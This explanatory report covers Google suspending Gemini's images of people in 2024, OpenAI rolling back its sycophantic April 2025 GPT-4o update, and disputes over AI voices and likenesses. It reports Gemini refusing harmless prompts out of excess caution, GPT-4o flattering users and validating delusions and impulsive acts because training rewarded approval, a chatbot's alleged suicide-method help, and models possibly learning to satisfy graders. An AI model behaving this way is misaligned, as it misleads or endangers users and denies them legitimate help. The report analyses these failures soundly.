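Google tuned Gemini's image feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see that range. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, gave this reasoning in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

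Google's *Release updates* (2025), a log of changes to the chatbot, dates the feature's launch to 1 February 2024. The chatbot was then called Bard and became Gemini a week later. A separate image model, Imagen 2, generated the pictures. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* claims "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming", meaning that testers had deliberately tried to provoke bad outputs.

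### The week of the suspension

Almost three weeks passed before complaints spread widely. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that on 21 February social media users began posting pictures in which Gemini had drawn the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. NBC Boston described several more examples. A request for a German soldier in 1943 produced a racially diverse group in German uniforms of the period, and a request for a "historically accurate" medieval British king produced a diverse set that included a woman. A question about Google's own founders produced images of Asian men. Other users couldn't get Gemini to draw a white person at all.

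On Wednesday, 21 February, Google admitted that the tool was "missing the mark". The next morning, it announced that it would pause images of people and "re-release an improved version soon". It had responded about a day after the posts went viral, or a few days after the earliest complaints. Google switched off all images of people together, so the first restriction and the full removal fall on the same date. It couldn't roll the feature back because the feature was so new.

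The suspension did not cover Gemini's written answers, which soon caused trouble too. On Sunday 25 February, an answer went viral in which Gemini called it difficult to say whether Elon Musk's tweets or Adolf Hitler had done more harm to society. Two days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, addressed both the text and the images in a memo to staff, which Semafor published in full. He wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", and called this "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, more thorough testing and a review of what had happened.

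### Two failures in opposite directions

Raghavan published his explanation on 23 February, the day after the suspension, and named two failures. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or a scene from a particular historical period. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

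He wrote that the excessive caution developed "over time" but did not explain how. Google may have tightened the safeguards after launch, or the change may have happened during development.

Nor did Google say how it had tuned for variety. It could have trained the model further, given it standing instructions, or added a step that rewrites each request before the image model receives it. Semafor blamed "fine-tuning", which is further training, and also "software guardrails" on top of the model, which are a different thing. The steps below are therefore an inference about how the fault could have arisen:

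1. A user types "a German soldier in 1943".
2. The software adds a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups".
3. The image model receives both parts as one description and can't tell which words came from the user.
4. It follows both, and draws 1943 German uniforms on people of several ethnicities.

Adding the same phrase to a request for an image of someone walking a dog does no harm. The mistake is adding it without checking whether it suits the subject.

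The screenshots fit this account, since they showed accurate uniforms on historically inaccurate people. One user also complained that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate. An instruction that the software kept adding would explain this better than gaps in the model's knowledge, though a single post is weak evidence.

### An experiment on other image models

Wan and colleagues showed that added instructions can have this effect. They built a set of 756 entries on groups of people in historical events, such as the soldiers in a particular battle, and used Wikipedia to record which races or genders took part. Two volunteers checked 130 entries and found about 93% correct. The researchers then asked two image models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion, to picture each group, first with a plain prompt and then with one of two phrases asking for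 diversity. Software sorted the faces into seven racial categories.

The results for race with DALL-E 3 were:

| Prompt | Racial categories correctly included or left out | Surplus racial categories per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a diversity phrase | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| With a diversity phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

The surplus is the average number of categories in the picture minus the number that took part in the event, calculated here from Wan and colleagues' published percentages. Even the plain prompts gave inaccurate pictures, and the diversity phrases made them less accurate.

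The last row of the table shows the researchers' proposed remedy, in which a language model looks up who was present and adds the facts to the prompt before the image model draws anything. This more than reversed the damage. But the test favours the remedy, because both the facts in the prompts and the answers the researchers used to mark the pictures came from Wikipedia.

Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had already switched off its images of people. The suspension stopped the bad pictures but also prevented outside researchers from measuring how often they occurred. The viral screenshots can't be used to estimate that rate, since people posted the failures and had little reason to post the pictures that came out right.

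### The political argument

Musk called Gemini "woke" and "racist", according to Morris, and conservatives accused Google of bias against white people. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, thought the affair showed too little expertise in AI ethics rather than too much concern with it. In her view, Google needed people who could plan for foreseeable uses of the tool. Mitchell had co-led Google's AI ethics group, whose leaders the company ousted in 2020 and 2021.

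Semafor took a third view, that the affair was a technical error and "isn't really about bias". It believed that nobody at Google had meant the tool to draw Vikings as Black people, and that an attempt to make the tool less biased had gone wrong.

The pictures don't show what Google intended, because overcorrecting for a tendency to draw white people would remove them from pictures where they belong, whether the designers were hostile or merely careless. The refusals were stronger evidence for the critics, since a user who asks for a white veterinarian has already specified the race, leaving the software nothing to correct. Raghavan answered that Google "did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group".

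Google apologised for the results and denied the alleged motive, but it kept its aim of reflecting its global user base. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote during the controversy that Google would continue to do this for open-ended prompts and would tune the feature further for historical ones. Pichai conceded more in his memo than Raghavan had in his post, acknowledging "bias" where Raghavan had called the images "embarrassing and wrong".

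### A few weeks that became six months

On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told a conference in Barcelona that he hoped to have the feature back "in the next couple of weeks, few weeks". Google announced its return 26 weeks later, on 28 August (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024). The feature had been available for 21 days before the suspension and was then absent for 188.

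Hassabis spoke four days after the suspension, when Google may not have known how much work the fix would take. Raghavan had been more careful, giving no date and promising to improve the feature "significantly" and test it extensively before turning it back on.

Google gave no reason for the delay when it announced the return. The repair was probably harder than it looked. If an added instruction caused the fault, engineers could have deleted it quickly, but Gemini might then have gone back to drawing one kind of person by default. To keep the variety without the errors, Gemini had to distinguish requests for historical figures from other requests. That is easy for "a German soldier in 1943" and harder for "a Viking", which could mean a historical figure or a character in a fantasy game.

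Such a repair is also difficult to test, because the tester has to know the right answers. *Synthetic History* (2025), a study of how image models depict the past, compared the people in generated pictures with those who would plausibly have been there. It found no reliable way to establish the facts for every culture, region, period and activity it covered, so it used a language model's estimates, which it described as a coarse approximation. Google would have had the same problem with any historical request that went beyond well-documented events.

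A second failure would also have harmed Google more than the first, because it would have discredited the apology. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 4.4% on the day Hassabis spoke, although other news may have contributed. Critics would have looked for errors as soon as the feature returned. If users made 100,000 historical requests on the first day and only 1 in 1,000 went wrong, they would still get about 100 bad pictures. One could be enough for another round of headlines. In his memo, five days after the suspension, Pichai reported "substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts". If he was right, Google may have spent much of the next six months fixing rarer errors and checking that the feature worked.

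A simpler possibility is that Google waited for a better model. It brought the feature back with Imagen 3, which it had previewed in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gems and Imagen 3, with people generation*. Replacing Imagen 2 may have been easier than repairing it, in which case the delay had more to do with Google's release schedule than with how hard the fault was to fix.

### The return, one group at a time

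Google restored the feature to different users and products at different times.

| Date | Who could generate images of people |
| --- | --- |
| 28 August 2024 | Google announces early access, in English, for subscribers to the paid Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans |
| 9 October 2024 | Google's log lists the feature for Gemini Advanced subscribers |
| 21 October 2024 | The log lists it for business customers who pay for the Gemini add-on to Workspace, Google's office software, when they use the Gemini app |
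| 7 February 2025 | Google reports that the feature is available, in English, to Workspace business customers inside Docs, Sheets, Drive, Slides, Gmail and Vids |
| Late February 2025 | The feature starts working on some free accounts |

In its August announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google promised early access "over the coming days" to all three paid plans, but its log doesn't record the feature until October. The October dates may mark the end of early access and the start of general availability. Google (2025) announced the Workspace stage in a weekly summary of product changes. The log has no entry for the final stage or the suspension. Li reported the final stage in *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*, after finding that the feature worked on some of the free accounts he checked.

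A staged return lets a company watch how a small group uses a feature before opening it to a larger one, and stop between steps if something goes wrong. Google also gave free users the new model, Imagen 3, starting in August, but allowed only subscribers to use it for the risky task of generating people. Google could then see how the model handled landscapes and animals for a large public. Because the feature returned first in English, Google's staff initially had only one language to check.

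In a case like this one, a staged return reduces the number of bad pictures more than it reduces the embarrassment each one causes. Fewer users will produce fewer bad pictures, but any subscriber can post a screenshot publicly, and a hostile user can pay for a month's access.

Google also had a commercial reason to begin with subscribers. The feature had once been free, but according to Li, free users who asked for a picture of a person received a message saying it was available only with Gemini Advanced and inviting them to subscribe. Starting with subscribers was both cautious and good for sales, so the order of release alone doesn't show which mattered more to Google.

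### New limits and unpublished tests

When the feature returned, Google ruled out four kinds of picture:

- photorealistic images of identifiable individuals
- depictions of minors
- excessively gory or violent scenes
- excessively sexual scenes

At the February launch, Google already filtered requests for named people and limited violent and sexually explicit images. Of the four limits, only the one on minors does not appear in Google's earlier public statements. None of them addresses the fault that led to the suspension, since they would all allow an image of a racially diverse group of soldiers in 1943 German uniforms.

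Google described the repair in one sentence, reporting that it had made technical changes, tested the feature with better evaluation sets and more red-teaming, and drawn up clear principles for it. An evaluation set is a fixed collection of prompts used to measure a model, and a better one might well have included historical scenes and requests for people of a specific ethnicity. But the announcement included no sample of the prompts, no error rates from before and after the repair, and no explanation of what had caused the fault or what had changed. Google also does not appear to have published the review that Pichai promised.

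Outsiders therefore had to take the company's word. Google had also claimed extensive red-teaming in February 2024, three weeks before the suspension. Thorough testing can still miss a fault that nobody thinks to look for, and the categories Google named at launch were violent, offensive and sexually explicit content. A picture that put the wrong people in a historical uniform might easily pass tests for those categories. The later tests may have been much better, and the free release in February 2025 did not lead to a second suspension, but neither point shows how often the new version depicted history accurately.

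### What Gemini permits now

Google has since made pictures of real people a selling point. On 26 August 2025, almost exactly a year after the restricted return, it released an image editor designed to keep a person looking the same from one picture to the next. Google's *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* promoted it for photos of the user's friends and family. Axios' *Google aims to be top banana in AI image editing* (2025) noted Google's claim that the subject would be less likely to end up looking like someone else after repeated edits.

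By April 2026, according to Google's help page *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, users could combine several uploaded photos into a new image and put themselves in different scenes. Android Authority reported that Gemini can also draw on labelled pictures of users and their loved ones in Google Photos if they connect the two services. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users* that free users in the United States gained access to such personalised images on 29 June 2026. In May 2026, Google added video avatars that look and sound like the subscriber (*Release Notes*, 2026). The newest image model, Nano Banana 2.1, is better still at preserving a person's appearance through repeated edits, according to *Google прокачала Nano Banana* (2026).

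The 2024 limit on identifiable individuals has therefore loosened, at least for people whose photos the user supplies. Users under 18 still cannot generate images on personal accounts. In December 2025, Google opened image generation on school accounts to pupils of all ages, subject to their school's settings (Google, 2025).

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* cover child safety, violence, harassment and sexual material, but contain no rule on when Gemini should vary the people in a picture. A user who asks for a picture of a doctor therefore cannot learn from the guidelines whether Google has instructed Gemini to vary the people it draws. Google does warn in the guidelines that the chatbot may sometimes produce content that "reflects limited viewpoints or includes overgeneralizations".

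## The sycophantic GPT-4o update, from training to rollback

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within five days. OpenAI could roll back the update because it had an earlier version to restore, which Google lacked for Gemini's images of people.

The update changed GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The updated model showed *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, ChatGPT praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". In another, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but OpenAI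 confirmed the general pattern and acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### How the training rewarded flattery

OpenAI described its training method in the longer of its two accounts of the episode. It starts with a base model and first applies *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate ideal answers that people or other models have written. *Reinforcement learning* comes next:

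1. OpenAI gives the model a prompt and asks it to write several responses.
2. It rates each response using *reward signals*, scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.
3. It adjusts the model's weights so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The weight given to each reward signal affects how the finished model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. The company considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users tend to approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

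For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model might write two replies.

| Reply | Main signal | User approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user approval has a weight of w, and the main signal has the remaining 1 − w, the total scores are:

Candid: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.9 − 0.5w

Flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

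The flattering reply wins when 0.8w > 0.3, that is, when approval has more than 37.5% of the weight. At 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.80 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin.

The example can also show why testing each change separately might miss the problem. Suppose two changes each move 20% of the weight to signals that favour flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but together they put the flattering reply ahead, 0.72 to 0.70. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The comparison is loose because memory and fresh data aren't reward signals.

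OpenAI published neither the real weights nor any test that removed one change at a time. It was also cautious in its public diagnosis, describing user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a firmer account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

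It is also unclear how new the thumbs data was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, described such feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. Only the longer account called it an additional signal in this update. OpenAI may have used the data less directly before.

### What the tests before release missed

OpenAI checked the update in four ways. One was *offline evaluations*, which score the model on evaluation sets for subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The update generally did well, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. It was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process.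 Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm. Someone who asks ChatGPT to judge a business plan, or who believes he is a prophet, isn't trying to misuse it. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. It reserved red-teaming for the most advanced models and for risky new products, and an update it expected to be "fairly subtle" may not have qualified.

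In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and compares it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the product. This test had the same weakness as the training. A model that had learned to earn approval would also earn it in the test, so a good result couldn't show whether the answers deserved approval.

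Before release, OpenAI staff chatted with the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks", and some of the expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion stayed outside the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, the company's main problem was that it didn't act on a fault its staff had detected.

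### Why OpenAI launched it anyway

OpenAI had to decide whether to launch the GPT-4o update, which had scored well but made the company's testers uneasy. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI's product team, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This helps explain why OpenAI chose to release the version known internally as HH from a handful of candidates. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

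People may return to a tool often because it helps them or because it flatters them, so frequent use is an ambiguous sign of success. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already run a month-long trial with 981 people, in which the participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, but the result was a reason not to treat daily use as proof that an update was good for users.

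The testers were the only people examining how the model treated its users, and none of the favourable metrics measured what worried them. A company can't stop a release for every tester's hunch, and tastes in tone differ, but OpenAI could have held this update back for a few days while it wrote a simple sycophancy test.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's longer account often gives the part of the day when a step happened, but no clock times. Two posts by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, add some detail, and Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces the one that describes the rollback.

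| Date (2025) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Altman announces that it has "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| 26–27 April | Users share examples of flattery while OpenAI monitors early use |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | OpenAI edits the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Staff meet in an improvised war room, and the rollback starts, at night according to Altman |
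| Tuesday 29 April | Free users are back on the old version, with paying users to follow later that day |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer account |

The first explanation came between the last two dates. VentureBeat (2025) puts it late on the night of 29 April.

OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the old and new versions, which someone had extracted from ChatGPT. The old one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, initially said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" phrase was not the cause of the sycophancy, and other observers noted that it had been in the prompt since long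 before the update.

The edit was the first restriction (t2), so the response time was about two days if complaints started on Friday, or less if they started over the weekend. Completion, from the edit to the end of the rollback, took about two more days. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, puts the rollback a week after the update, but OpenAI's dates show that it ended at most five days after the release began.

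### Internal monitoring or public complaint

OpenAI wrote that it spent two days monitoring "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as expected. This account makes the decision sound like the result of routine monitoring, but users were also mocking the chatbot in public. Fortune described a weekend of complaints on social media, including a screenshot in which GPT-4o encouraged a person who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Altman conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

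Public complaint was probably the stronger trigger. OpenAI had received internal warnings before the release and had overruled them. The update had done well on usage figures in the A/B test, and there is no obvious reason why those figures would have worsened in two days. The company was also not looking for the most serious effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In March, Altman had received many puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. He asked colleagues to look into them, but OpenAI went ahead with the April update.

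OpenAI hasn't published its internal signals from that weekend, so they may have mattered more than they appear to here. User feedback also belongs to both categories, because a thumbs-down is a private complaint that the company can count.

### Which promised changes can be checked

OpenAI promised reforms in both of its accounts. In July 2025, Georgetown Law objected that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had carried them out, because it had published no technical details and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the next default model, made a partial check possible in August. OpenAI later released two more documents of this type, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update.

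| Promise | Later evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Test for sycophancy before release | Published scores for GPT-5, but no sycophancy section among the safety tests for GPT-5.5 Instant or the August 2026 update |
| Train models away from sycophancy | OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal |
| Improve A/B tests | OpenAI measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5 |
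| Explain updates and their known limitations | The August 2026 update had its own system card, which lists results that got worse |
| Offer a choice of personalities | By November 2025, users could choose options such as "candid" or "friendly" |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | No published case of a blocked launch in the cards' safety results |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test | No results from such a test in the cards' safety sections |

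Sycophancy scores are missing in 2026, but OpenAI may have kept testing privately or counted some of the same behaviour under other headings. The newer cards report simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, which the company calls a more rigorous test than fixed dialogues. These scores don't replace the missing ones, because a model can praise a bad business plan without making the user emotionally reliant on the model.

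OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over bad behaviour, because the mistake had been a decision to launch. It said it would act on qualitative warnings "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This still leaves OpenAI considerable discretion, as its August 2026 update shows. In simulated conversations about self-harm with deliberately difficult users, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% in the previous default model to 9.9% in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model anyway, saying that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to investigate the discrepancy.

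OpenAI again gave more weight to a test on real users than to a warning from inside the company, as it had in April 2025. The 2026 test was better because OpenAI looked for harmful responses rather than measuring approval, and most real users are less provocative than the simulated ones. A small trial could still miss a rare and serious failure.

Willison thought the most significant reform was the promise of proper release notes. The April update shows why they are useful. OpenAI had not announced it in advance and included too little in its notes about what had changed, so users had to discover the new personality themselves.

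### How sycophantic the restored version was

The rollback returned users to the late-March version, known internally as GG. OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", and it probably was compared with HH. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI chose not to go back further because that would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

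After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked the restored version of ChatGPT whether the reporter was a god (CNN, 2025). ChatGPT first offered to explore the idea in a "philosophical or metaphorical sense", then added that no evidence supported the literal claim. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered, "Nah, you're not a god". One exchange with each model can't establish how either usually behaved.

OpenAI's own measurements are more useful. For the GPT-5 system card, the company tested models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and could draw out a bad response. A lower score means less sycophancy.

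| Model | Sycophancy score | Change from GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | −64% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | −72% |

In early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. The GPT-4o line therefore still had plenty of room for improvement more than three months after the rollback. These figures can't show how much the rollback helped, because OpenAI gave no scores for HH or GG, and the GPT-4o version it tested in August may have differed from both.

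The comparison may also overstate GPT-5's improvement. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and if it graded the finished model in a similar way, GPT-5 may have learned to satisfy the grader as well as to flatter less. The April update failed because of the same weakness, when a measure of quality became a training target. The online results are somewhat reassuring because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI graded those conversations too and called the results preliminary.

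Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. That same month, OpenAI reported that a further update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced by 65–80% the responses that fell short of its standards.

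Sycophancy is hard to track across models because researchers measure different behaviours under the same name. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of where in training sycophancy arises, uses three tests. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, with objections that escalate from a simple denial to a supposed citation. The second counts how often it echoes the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology. The third, called ELEPHANT, measures how far it protects the user's self-image. A model could keep its correct answers when challenged and still tell users they were right to treat someone badly.

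*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) adapts ELEPHANT to compare replies from the API and the app. Many researchers test models through the API, while the public uses an app with its own system prompt and features. The study gave each model the same 1,000 prompts by both routes, using posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A grading model recorded whether each reply validated the writer, avoided plain criticism, or accepted the writer's framing of the dispute. As the title states, sycophancy differed between the routes, so an API score may not describe what ChatGPT users see. The grader was itself a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its own leniency could affect the results.

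Sycophancy also occurs in other companies' models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Sharma and colleagues that examined it in five assistants, and another by Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI systems validated users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Rolling back an update can remove the extra sycophancy it added, but the earlier version has usually learned from human approval too.

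OpenAI briefly removed GPT-4o in August 2025, but users forced the company to bring it back. The model then remained available until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) gives these dates.

### What the lawsuits allege

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued in August 2025. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and, in its final messages, gave him practical help with the method.

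The short-lived April update cannot explain conversations that began in March. The Raine complaint concerns ChatGPT's behavior over a longer period, which the rollback did not address.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and that it released the April update without testing specifically for sycophancy. Altman accepted that a tiny share of users, those in a fragile mental state, could run into "serious problems". The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

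These admissions and reports do not establish that the chatbot caused any particular death. Some people who were already ill would have had a crisis anyway, and may have turned to ChatGPT because they were unwell. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate indicates how many vulnerable people an update could reach, but not how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

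## Complaints over voices, faces and copyrighted characters

Complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o came mostly from its users, but other reversals begin with someone who may never have used the product, such as an actor who hears a voice like her own in a chatbot or a studio that finds its cartoon characters in AI videos. These complainants often have lawyers, and can name a legal right the company may have violated.

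### Publicity rights, copyright and trademark

The *right of publicity* is a person's right to control commercial use of their identity, including their name, face and voice. In the United States it comes mostly from state law, so its strength varies by state. According to the Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, Ford asked the singer Bette Midler in the 1980s to let it use her voice in advertisements. She declined, and Ford hired an impersonator. Midler sued, and an appeals court ruled in her favour. A company can therefore violate someone's rights by imitating their famous voice to sell a product, even if it doesn't use a recording of them.

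Lawmakers have begun to deal with digital copies specifically. In 2024, California passed a law that requires performers' consent for digital replicas of them (NPR, 2025). Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would give people nationwide legal control over copies of their voice and appearance, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta scraps AI Muse Image feature that scraped Instagram accounts*.

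Copyright protects creative works, including films, drawings and distinctive fictional characters, but not a person's face or natural voice. A studio can therefore use copyright to object to a video of its cartoon character, while an actor who objects to a video of himself usually has to rely on the right of publicity. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so the person in the picture may have no copyright claim.

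Trademark law protects names, logos and other signs that identify a product's supplier. A claim usually depends on whether customers would be confused, for example into thinking that a singer had endorsed an app. Music Business Worldwide reports that Taylor Swift applied in April 2026 to register her voice and likeness as federal trademarks.

A complainant can benefit from these rights without winning in court. A company may remove one voice or block one name to end a dispute, even when it thinks it would win, because a lawsuit is expensive and can force it to hand over internal messages about how it built the product.

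### Opt-in, opt-out and who gets heard

Under an *opt-in* system, a company may use someone's face, voice or work only after that person agrees, while under an *opt-out* system it may do so until the person objects. The difference matters most for people who never hear about the choice, because under an opt-out system the company can take their silence as permission.

Suppose 60% of a social network's users would refuse to appear in strangers' AI images, and only 5% of users find the relevant setting. If objectors are no more likely than others to find it, an opt-out system protects 3% of users and leaves 57% available against their wishes. An opt-in system avoids this but excludes the 38% who would have agreed and never found the setting. A company that wants a feature to work on launch day therefore has a reason to prefer opt-out.

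A single complainant with lawyers can often get a faster response than thousands of annoyed users. The company knows whom to negotiate with and what the complainant wants, and a narrow change may be enough. A celebrity's licensing fee may also be large enough to justify a lawsuit. An ordinary user has less money at stake, may not know that anyone has used their picture, and can't settle on behalf of everyone else.

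Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, told NPR (2025) that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. An opt-out system that relies on them to do so will miss many uses, even when the owner is a large studio with lawyers.

### OpenAI's Sky voice

OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to speak in September 2023. Users could choose from five voices, including Sky, that were sampled from professional actors. The dates below come from OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024).

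| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10 May 2023 | The casting team calls for actors and receives over 400 submissions in less than a week |
| June–July 2023 | The five chosen actors record their voices in San Francisco |
| 11 September 2023 | Sam Altman asks the actor Scarlett Johansson about becoming a sixth voice; she declines a week later |
| 25 September 2023 | OpenAI releases Sky and the other four voices |
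| 10 May 2024 | Altman asks Johansson's team whether she would reconsider |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4o |
| 15 May 2024 | OpenAI begins talking to Johansson's team about her concerns |
| 19 May 2024 | OpenAI suspends Sky |

OpenAI first published this account on the day of the suspension. It added a mention of Altman's original approach to Johansson three days later, after she had made the approach public.

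Sky was the voice in the GPT-4o demonstration, and viewers soon compared it with Johansson's performance in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an operating system. Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the film's title on X, according to NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024). Johansson said the voice was so like hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference. Her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking exactly how it had made Sky, and she said OpenAI then "reluctantly agreed" to take the voice down, Good Morning America reported. Altman described the suspension as a gesture of respect and apologised for not communicating better.

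OpenAI announced the suspension just before midnight on Sunday 19 May, and Johansson first accused the company publicly in a statement on Monday. Many other people had already noticed the resemblance by then. Her private complaint and the public comparisons overlapped that week, so the timing cannot show which had more effect.

The evidence that OpenAI copied Johansson is weaker than the public reaction suggested. The Washington Post reviewed documents and brief recordings and interviewed people involved in the casting. It found that OpenAI had hired Sky's actor months before Altman first contacted Johansson, and that the actor's natural voice in her first test sounded identical to Sky. The casting flier specified "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices. The actor's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film. Some of this evidence came from OpenAI itself, and the agent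 spoke anonymously, but the recordings are hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI cloned Johansson's voice.

Johansson might still have had a claim. Mitch Glazier, who heads the Recording Industry Association of America, thought her case could be strong and compared it with Midler's. One important difference is that Ford hired its impersonator after Midler refused, whereas OpenAI hired Sky's actor before it asked Johansson. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify the voice as Johansson's. He thought Altman's post and repeated approaches to her counted against OpenAI. Even if nobody meant to imitate her, the post linked the product to her role. OpenAI suspended Sky before any court considered these questions.

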